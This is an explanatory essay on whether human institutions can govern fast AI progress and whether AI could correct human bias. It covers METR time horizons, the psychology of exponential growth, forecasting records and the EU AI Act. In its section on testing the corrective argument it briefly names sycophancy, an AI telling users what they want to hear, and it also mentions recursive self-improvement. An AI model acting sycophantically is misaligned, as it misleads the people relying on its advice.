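# Can human values and institutions steer rapid AI development, and could AI correct human bias?

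## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as translating a letter or writing software. Most current debate about AI concerns language models, which are systems that learn to predict text. They underlie today's chatbots and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models. Many of the people who build them expect AI to become transformative, meaning it would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

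That prospect raises two questions, which people usually argue over together. One is whether human judgement, moral concern and political institutions are good enough to govern a technology that advances within months. The other is whether AI could make up for human failings by deciding, or helping people decide, more accurately and fairly. Both start from the observation that people often decide badly, but they lead to nearly opposite advice. The first suggests holding AI back until institutions catch up, and the second suggests using more of it inside those institutions. Someone can accept both arguments, but they are in tension because the officials who would choose, buy and audit a corrective AI are the same ones pessimists expect to respond late.

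### The two arguments

Pessimists about steering reason roughly as follows.

1. AI's capabilities change greatly within months.
2. Its harms may be large and hard to reverse.
3. Human judgement and politics respond late, mostly after harm has become visible.
4. A late response cannot repair a large, irreversible harm.
5. So steering will fail unless governments and companies take unusual measures, such as pacing: deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safeguards can keep up.

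Supporters of AI as a corrective reason like this.

1. Human decisions are biased and noisy.
2. AI can make some of the same decisions with less bias and less noise.
3. Whoever decides more accurately should advise the people in charge, or take their place.
4. So AI should advise or decide.

Much of the pessimists' case rests on their third step. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a 2023 essay in Just Security, gives institutional reasons for it. Power over AI has moved to private companies, which released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022. Most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and international bodies handle collective problems badly. Because the conclusion includes the word "unusual", it is false if ordinary regulation and lawsuits turn out to be enough, even where the earlier steps are true.

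The corrective argument is weakest at its third step, because accuracy is not the same as legitimacy, the right to decide for others. A judge who reads a computer's risk score and then rules as she sees fit has only taken advice. A handover, which gives AI systems final authority over decisions that people or institutions now make, needs a much stronger defence. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi reports that many commentators, including himself, oppose giving the future over to AI, and that many also expect strong pressure to do so.

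### Values, judgement and institutions

"Humans can't cope with this" may mean a failure of values (what people care about), judgement (what they believe will happen) or institutions (which determine what gets done). Any one of these can fail while the others work.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies have managed dangerous technologies, supplies historical examples. Scientists traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s. Before then, a city that cared a great deal about its air and had capable officials could still have left the exhaust alone because it lacked a correct belief about the cause. When climate change reached the policy agenda, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed two to three decades earlier that it could matter, so the larger failure lay with institutions. It would be a failure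 of values if a government correctly forecast that an AI system would ruin a trade in a neighbouring country and had the power to prevent it, but did nothing because the victims do not vote at home, a decision that a better forecast would not change.

Short-termism means giving later costs and benefits less weight than the decision-maker's own stated aims would justify. A minister who says she cares about the next century but budgets as if it did not exist is short-termist, whereas one who openly does not care about it has unusual values. Short-termism is harder to classify because the fault may lie in the minister's thinking or in the electoral calendar.

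AI could help with some of these failures more than others. It could plausibly improve judgement and speed up some institutional paperwork. But Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, though otherwise bullish about the technology's speed, concedes that more intelligence cannot make an election happen sooner. A more accurate forecast also doesn't determine whose interests should count.

### Bias and noise

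A bias is an error that leans predictably in one direction. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. Suppose five officials each receive the same file on a firm that has dumped waste, and the correct fine is $1,000. They set fines of $800, $1,100, $1,200, $1,400 and $1,500. The average is $1,200, so the office has a bias of $200 towards severity. The fines scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about $245. This scatter is the noise, and it makes the firm's fine depend on which official handles the file.

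Statisticians often score errors by squaring them and taking the mean. The result equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, which here is 40,000 + 60,000 = 100,000.

| Who decides | Fines for the same case | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | $800 to $1,500 | +$200 | $245 | 100,000 |
| Program A | $1,200 every time | +$200 | 0 | 40,000 |
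| Program B | $1,400 every time | +$400 | 0 | 160,000 |

Program A is exactly as severe as the officials on average, but removes 60% of the squared error. Program B is just as consistent as Program A but does worse than the officials. The office could match Program A without AI by having all five officials read every file and averaging their figures. A fair trial should therefore compare AI with simple remedies like this, as well as with a single official.

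Bias is also harder to measure than noise. Anyone can detect noise by giving the same file to five people and comparing their decisions, but detecting bias requires a correct answer, which the example assumed. In courts and welfare offices, people dispute what the correct answer is, so developers generally use a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of what people care about. For example, a system might predict a new arrest instead of a new crime. Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on whether algorithms that predict a proxy beat experts.

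### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge gave the worry about late responses its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this out as a formal dilemma in which early control fails because nobody can predict the consequences, and later control fails because the technology has become rigid. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were clear, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

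Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, so she would not have known how much flexibility to buy. Croy argues instead that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

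*Social Control of Technological Risks* recasts the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and argues that history refutes only the extreme version. Engineers never fully understood how a nuclear plant or an air-traffic system might fail, but the danger was confined to a limited number of facilities under competent operators, who could build in several layers of safety. The hardest risks to manage have been those that cause harm in a newly discovered way, those that depend on how people react to an invention, and those of loosely defined technologies. The article puts AI in the last group.

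Frontier AI also seems to meet some of the favourable conditions. Few companies can train the largest models, and Just Security notes that regulators could inspect the hardware much as they inspect laboratories that handle hazardous substances. Anthropic is less hopeful, arguing that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

The pacing problem is the related complaint that technology changes faster than the law and the bodies that oversee it. A quicker legislature or a slower technology would solve it, but might not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, since even a slow technology can become entrenched before anyone understands it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe a small example of the pacing problem. Their International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, appeared in January 2025, and by October they judged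 a yearly report too slow and issued an interim update. Over roughly that period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

Some delay in regulating a technology is deliberate and sensible. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that an innovation may fail before any rule is needed, and that regulators who act too early may write bad rules. So a gap between a technology and its law is weak evidence of failure until we know what harm the delay caused.

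### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of the speed of AI development comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can run unattended.

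METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. By May 2026 METR was running out of tasks to measure with, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

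*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models lagged on work that calls for judgement: METR staff found none of the new AI tests they designed useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the corrective argument, which depends on AI being good at questions that no program can mark automatically.

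Critics question what the horizon measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human test-takers is small and biased. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Frontier models passed through the easier range at around the time the trend appeared to steepen, so part of the speed-up may be an artefact of the scale. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on real internal work to argue that practical horizons are far shorter than METR's, with the gap widening during 2026. His point about absolute levels is strong, since METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

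The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR examined during an eleven-week study inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI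 #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index.

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Although Anthropic sells Claude, it says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls, its staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

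The same Anthropic essay describes a test of research judgement. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's own step 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with that record helps a great deal if people know when they are going wrong, but could do harm if they always follow its suggestions.

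These figures raise the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. METR found that people still controlled the research and AI mostly assisted, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. METR estimates that AI accounts for about four-fifths of the recent speed-up, but it describes this estimate as very uncertain.

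The first step of the pessimists' argument still holds despite most of these objections, at least for work that a computer can check. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would grow about tenfold during a two-year legislative process.

### Why cases can test the arguments

Nobody can settle either argument from its premises alone, because how well the premises hold varies with the situation. People respond late to some dangers and promptly to others, and a program may be fairer than a tax inspector but worse than a nurse. We can see which conditions made the difference by looking at specific cases.

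The pessimists gain support from cases in which people understood a danger, had the authority to act, and still waited until the technology was too entrenched to change. Ordinary laws that restrained a profitable technology in time count against them, and the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals is the obvious candidate. Late action is weak evidence by itself, since it can still work. American regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before cleaning them up, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a qualified success, provided the environment could tolerate the delay. A good outcome can also mislead. Biologists paused their early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), assessed the danger, and went on without disaster, but according to the same article they may just have been lucky.

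The useful cases for testing the corrective argument are those in which people and AI faced the same decisions and someone later checked the results against an outcome that matters. The comparison has to be with how officials actually decide in their everyday work. The argument would gain support if AI reduced errors without shifting them onto one group of people, and if officials who used the system made better decisions in practice. Three failures would weaken it: a program repeating the prejudices in old records across a whole country at once; automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong; and sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

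A few well-documented cases are not a random sample, so counting the successes and failures among them will not give a probability. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Generalizing from older technologies to AI is harder, because the societies that learned to manage cars and aircraft had decades to do so.

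## How people judge fast growth, large numbers and distant harm

The pessimists say people respond late to danger, and psychology offers one explanation. In experiments, people extrapolate accelerating trends badly, pay little attention to the size of a harm, and care less about victims who live far away or do not yet exist. If officials share these weaknesses, they could misjudge AI even with good data and honest intentions. The findings are mostly solid, but they support a narrower conclusion than many writers on AI risk have drawn.

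### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large such a quantity will become. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave the standard demonstration in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Nine in ten participants gave less than half that.

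*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) restated the model that fitted these answers. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, where e is about 2.718 and b is the growth rate, people extrapolate as if it were αe^(βb). β is the share of the growth rate they take into account, and α is a constant that differs from person to person. Both equal 1 for someone with no bias. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, a typical person who saw numbers would multiply 148 by about 1.22 five times and forecast 400 instead of 22,000. A typical person who saw a graph would forecast about 180.

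People can easily make the same error with the time horizons that METR measures. Suppose the horizon rises from one hour to two hours in four months. One official expects it to gain another hour every four months, while a colleague expects it to keep doubling.

| Time since the start | Adding an hour every four months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 8 hours |
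| 2 years | 7 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 10 hours | 512 hours |

At four months the evidence fits both forecasts. After a year they differ by a factor of two, which a sceptic could blame on a noisy test, and after two years by a factor of nine. But the colleague could compound the growth rate correctly and still be wrong, because the rate may not last. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months after the first year, the horizon at two years would be about 23 hours, and her forecast would be almost three times the actual figure.

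Education and awareness do not remove the bias. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, questioned 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, in March 2020, when the news was full of epidemic curves. They excluded science and mathematics students and recruited many future lawyers, doctors and architects. Participants read that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and estimated the total after 30 days without a calculator. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000. Most participants also expected the others to answer too low, so they knew about the bias and still showed it.

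A second group read about the same growth, described as infections doubling every three days, and their median answer was 256,000. When growth was slower, doubling every eight days, the median in this format was 15,000, compared with a true figure of about 13,000. METR is therefore right to report doubling times. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the same epidemic, found that forecasts were also much better when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

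Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) link people's misjudgment of growth to their support for policy in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They put the early figures too high and the later ones too low, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's remarks at the time. This difference suggests that people's errors partly depend on what they have heard.

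In the third study, every participant learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half estimated the total after 15 days directly, and the other half worked up to it in three-day steps. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. The effect on support was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.024), and the study measured survey answers, not behaviour. Even so, it is some of the most direct evidence that this bias can change what people want from their government.

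The tendency to underestimate exponential growth comes from a sensible habit. Epidemics, fashions and animal populations seldom grow exponentially for long, so people who lower their forecasts are often right. Experimenters remove this reason for caution by asking what will happen if the growth continues, but nobody can guarantee that growth in AI will continue.

### Large numbers and human extinction

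People also respond weakly to the number of victims, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel.

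People's answers about the birds may be more reasonable than they look. Each group saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, and few households could have offered a hundred times $80. Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) gathered some thirty studies in which people offered more money for larger benefits, though not always in proportion. *Behavioral Attenuation*, by Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), examined 30 experiments on matters ranging from saving and taxes to forecasting. In 93% of them, people who were less sure of the best decision responded less to the facts that should have driven it. If scope neglect works in a similar way, it comes partly from confusion about what a large number should mean for a decision, and clear comparisons could reduce it.

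Judging how bad human extinction would be takes both a sense of scale and concern for the distant future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge extinction, using 2,507 British and American participants and a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then said which was worse, the step from the first outcome to the second or the step from the second to the third. Most people in the study thought that extinction needed preventing, but only about 23% of those given the plain version of the puzzle said that the step from 80% to everybody was worse.

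That majority's answer is arithmetically sound, since with eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more. The second step is worse only if the loss of all later generations counts heavily. The researchers varied the question to find out whether people had rejected that idea or had not thought of it. Nearly half judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers spelled out the long-term consequences, and a clear majority agreed when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. Many people therefore seem to overlook later generations more because they focus on the immediate deaths than because they are indifferent to the future.

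Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, rather than over whether extinction matters. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast superhuman AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample, and the reasons they gave may not be why they hold their views. Still, this evidence suggests that better forecasts would help with this dispute more than appeals to care about the future.

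### Arguments that people are unfit for the task

Yudkowsky (2008), who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of danger from AI, applied the psychology of bias to disasters in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He emphasises availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People more easily think of words that begin with R than words with R as the third letter, although the latter are more common in English. Similarly, people who live on flood plains prepare for the floods they remember, and many decline insurance against a worse one even when it is subsidised. Nobody remembers an extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of one.

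Davies and Roy-Stang extended this list to AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). A development team might guard against a product's obvious harms but set no goal broad enough to cover the others. A manager might judge a project's chances from one famous success and give too little weight to how often similar projects fail, an error called base-rate neglect. These examples are plausible, but Davies and Roy-Stang reviewed existing research and ran no experiments on such people. They propose studies to test whether the biases operate as they predict.

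Psychologists have named over 200 biases, often under overlapping labels and with no accepted scheme for sorting them, according to Davies and Roy-Stang's review. With a list that long, a critic can find a bias to explain almost any opinion or its opposite, which is a difficulty for arguments that attribute opinions to bias. Availability bias, for example, can work in both directions. Davies and Roy-Stang note that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots, or who reads doom-laden headlines every day, may overrate the danger, while repeated advertising about safety could have the reverse effect.

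One experiment that Yudkowsky retells also gives a reason to doubt alarming stories. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone. For the same reason, a detailed account of how AI destroys humanity could seem likelier than it is, and so could a detailed account of how everything turns out well. People can't tell from a list of biases which side is wrong, so they have to assess the evidence about AI directly.

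Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu moved the charge from judgement to values in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, where a person could affect only nearby people in the near future.
2. It therefore favours kin and acquaintances, discounts the future, responds poorly to numbers, and treats causing harm as much worse than allowing it.
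3. Modern technology lets small groups cause enormous harm, and lets millions of people jointly cause harm for which none of them feels responsible.
4. Democracies depend on voters with this psychology, so they struggle to demand sacrifices for strangers and later generations.
5. Humanity should therefore look for ways to improve its moral motivation, including drugs or other biomedical means if safe ones exist.

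Persson and Savulescu wrote mainly about climate change and weapons of mass destruction, but the third step also fits a technology that a few companies build and everybody lives with. Their remedy drew most of the criticism. John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), had already objected to their earlier work, arguing that such treatment could take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right loses its value. Persson and Savulescu also admit that morally defective people would have to design the improvement and hand it out, a problem that corrective AI shares.

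In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make a deeper criticism of the first two steps. They accept that evolution shaped morality but deny that it fixed the limits of moral concern. They point to the abolition of slavery, the advance of women's rights and laws against cruelty to animals, which extended protection to people and animals that earlier moralities had left out. On their account, people develop a narrow morality where disease, scarcity and hostile outsiders threaten them, and can develop a broader one where life is secure, so worsening conditions can undo these gains.

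This refutes the strong claim that human nature rules out concern for distant people, but such concern can take decades to change the law. The organised British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, and Parliament did not pass its act abolishing slavery in most of the empire until 1833. If moral concern has to spread that slowly before governments act on AI, they will act too late. However, a government does not need to wait for its citizens to care about people in the year 3000. Many of the feared harms would fall on people now alive, who have a self-interested reason to want protection.

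Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, defends human judgement on different grounds. In *I Think, Therefore I Err* (2005), he describes flat printed dots that look either hollow or raised, and that switch when the reader turns the page upside down. The brain doesn't have enough information to know what is there, so it guesses based on how the world usually is. That guess is wrong for the printed dots but right almost everywhere else. Gigerenzer thinks many so-called biases arise in the same way. The psychologist Hertwig and a co-author add that experimenters long relied on a single method that gives people no chance to practise or learn from experience, which made people look less rational than they are.

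How well Gigerenzer's defence applies to AI depends on what people can learn. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, call an environment "kind" when the setting in which people learn closely matches the one in which they must later judge. A weather forecaster who hears every day whether it rained works in a kind environment. People who must judge next year's AI from last year's lack that match, and a truly catastrophic mistake would leave them no chance to learn from it. The defence therefore supports everyday judgement better than judgement about frontier AI. Pessimists can argue that people are applying good habits to an unfamiliar case, which is a better argument than the claim that people are simply irrational.

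### The record of human forecasts of AI

Many forecasts have underestimated AI progress, but if exponential growth bias governed opinion about AI, forecasts would do so consistently. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from a professional forecasting firm and published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition still works when images have been deliberately tampered with.

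The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern over a longer period. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, about half specialists in various risks and half superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), covered four AI milestones. One was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. On average across the four milestones, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7% probability, and the specialists 24.6%.

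Those figures support the pessimists, with some qualifications. All four milestones depended largely on the same surge in language models, so they count as far fewer than four independent tests. The same forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Forecasters who were more accurate about the near term were neither more nor less worried about the long-run danger. A 25% chance is also substantial, and a government that prepared for outcomes to which specialists gave those odds would have been in a reasonable position, whatever it thought of the specialists' median forecast.

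Other forecasters have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding early in 2027 and becoming vastly superhuman by the end of that year. Its forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best system reached about 75%. Members of the team later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast. Those results cover only the scenario's early period, and its large claims about 2027 are still unresolved.

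On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median predicted date for "weakly general" AI fell to about 2026 during 2023 and has since risen to 2028. Part of this shift may come from the question's criteria, which include passing a demanding conversation test and mastering an old Atari game. A very useful system could still fail one of these tests.

Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress were mostly answering questions about single tests with clear scoring, while those who overestimated it were often predicting a general ability or the automation of a whole job. Progress has been fastest on work that a computer can check, so the same expert could easily underestimate AI's progress on a mathematics paper and expect it to replace an engineer too soon. Exponential growth bias explains at most part of this pattern, because forecasters who can compound a growth rate correctly still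 disagree about which trends matter and how long they will last.

### Groups, organisations and training

Government decisions usually involve groups of people. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer compared individuals with groups in *Bias in Judgment* (1996) and found that discussion shrinks some biases and magnifies others. It helps most when a member who has the right answer can prove it to the rest. This is possible with exponential growth, since an analyst with a spreadsheet can show a minister that six doublings turn 1 into 64. But nobody can prove how much a future generation should count. Averaging opinions doesn't solve this, because any bias the members share remains.

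Training has produced modest gains. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports on four years of tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events. A course of less than an hour on probability and common errors improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. For exponential growth, changing how the problem is presented has worked better than explaining the mistake. Lammers and colleagues succeeded with a three-sentence warning, but they note that earlier research had found the bias hard to correct, and Schonger and Sele's students erred despite knowing about it. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling numbers instead of rising ones, such as the land available per person in place of the population, and about a quarter of the students then extrapolated correctly.

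Davies and Roy-Stang suggest changing office routines as well as individual ones. A company could require its developers to write down several possible risks before choosing which to work on, and an adviser could give each board member the options in a different random order, so that the same option doesn't always benefit from being first. These measures require few resources, but few people have tested them on decisions about AI. Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can backfire, because clever people use what they learn to dismiss their opponents and forget to apply it to themselves.

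Organisations can also have reasons to get a risk wrong. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, compares how American agencies treat risks that other people create with how they treat risks they create themselves. Regulators often act when a private activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. In 2000 a government laboratory switched on a particle collider that might in theory create a form of matter capable of destroying the Earth. The chance of creating such matter was no more than one in 10,000 according to one earlier model, and a report commissioned by the laboratory called this a comfortable margin. Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 risk of losing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths.

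The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicists. Their figure was an upper limit from one model, and they later lowered it to one in 100,000. No serious commentator thought the disaster likely. But the scientists who judged the danger had an interest in the experiment, and teaching them about exponential growth or availability bias would not have changed that. AI companies that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest. Johnson would let citizens sue agencies over experiments of this kind, so that a judge with no stake in the research would decide whether the risk is acceptable.

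## The EU AI Act and the speed of lawmaking

The European Union began writing its AI Act before most people had used a chatbot, and it is still amending the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems carry few duties or none.

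### The law and the models it governs

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft classified systems by their intended purpose, which suited a market where a developer built one program to read X-rays and another to rank job applicants. General-purpose models fit that scheme badly, and the draft had no rules for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later the EU's governments settled their negotiating position, which mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail for later. The European Parliament added duties for developers of these models in June 2023, and Parliament and the governments agreed on a final text that December.

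The table lists the main steps alongside METR's 50% time horizons. METR changed its tests during this period, so the figures are reliable only for the broad pattern.

| Date | Step in the law | What the best models could do | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs but often loses the thread | About 10 seconds |
| November 2022 | Governments are finishing their position | ChatGPT holds conversations and writes short programs | About 40 seconds |
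| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | GPT-4 does well on professional exams | About 5 minutes |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixes small faults in software | About 20 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for model providers | Models reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad | About 90 minutes |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Agents find security flaws and break into real systems | 16 hours or more |

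Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties.

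Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 as well. Six days before the deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit, policing and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. A system that reaches the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement could therefore permanently exempt some private systems, and it gives companies a reason to launch early.

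### Why it took so long

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that the Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Much of that time went on the ordinary stages of EU lawmaking, in which the Commission drafts a law, Parliament and the governments each amend it, and the two then negotiate a common text. These stages give the people affected a chance to find mistakes. In this case the delay also improved the law, partly by luck, because it gave legislators time to take ChatGPT into account. If the EU had adopted the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have had no rules for the most important AI models, and the EU would have had to start again.

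Lobbying is harder to defend. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead of binding duties on general-purpose models. France and Germany had promising AI start-ups to protect. Legislators need to hear what companies know about the cost of a rule, but people who might be harmed by a badly tested model had no comparable organisation. The final text kept binding duties and limited the heaviest ones to the most capable models.

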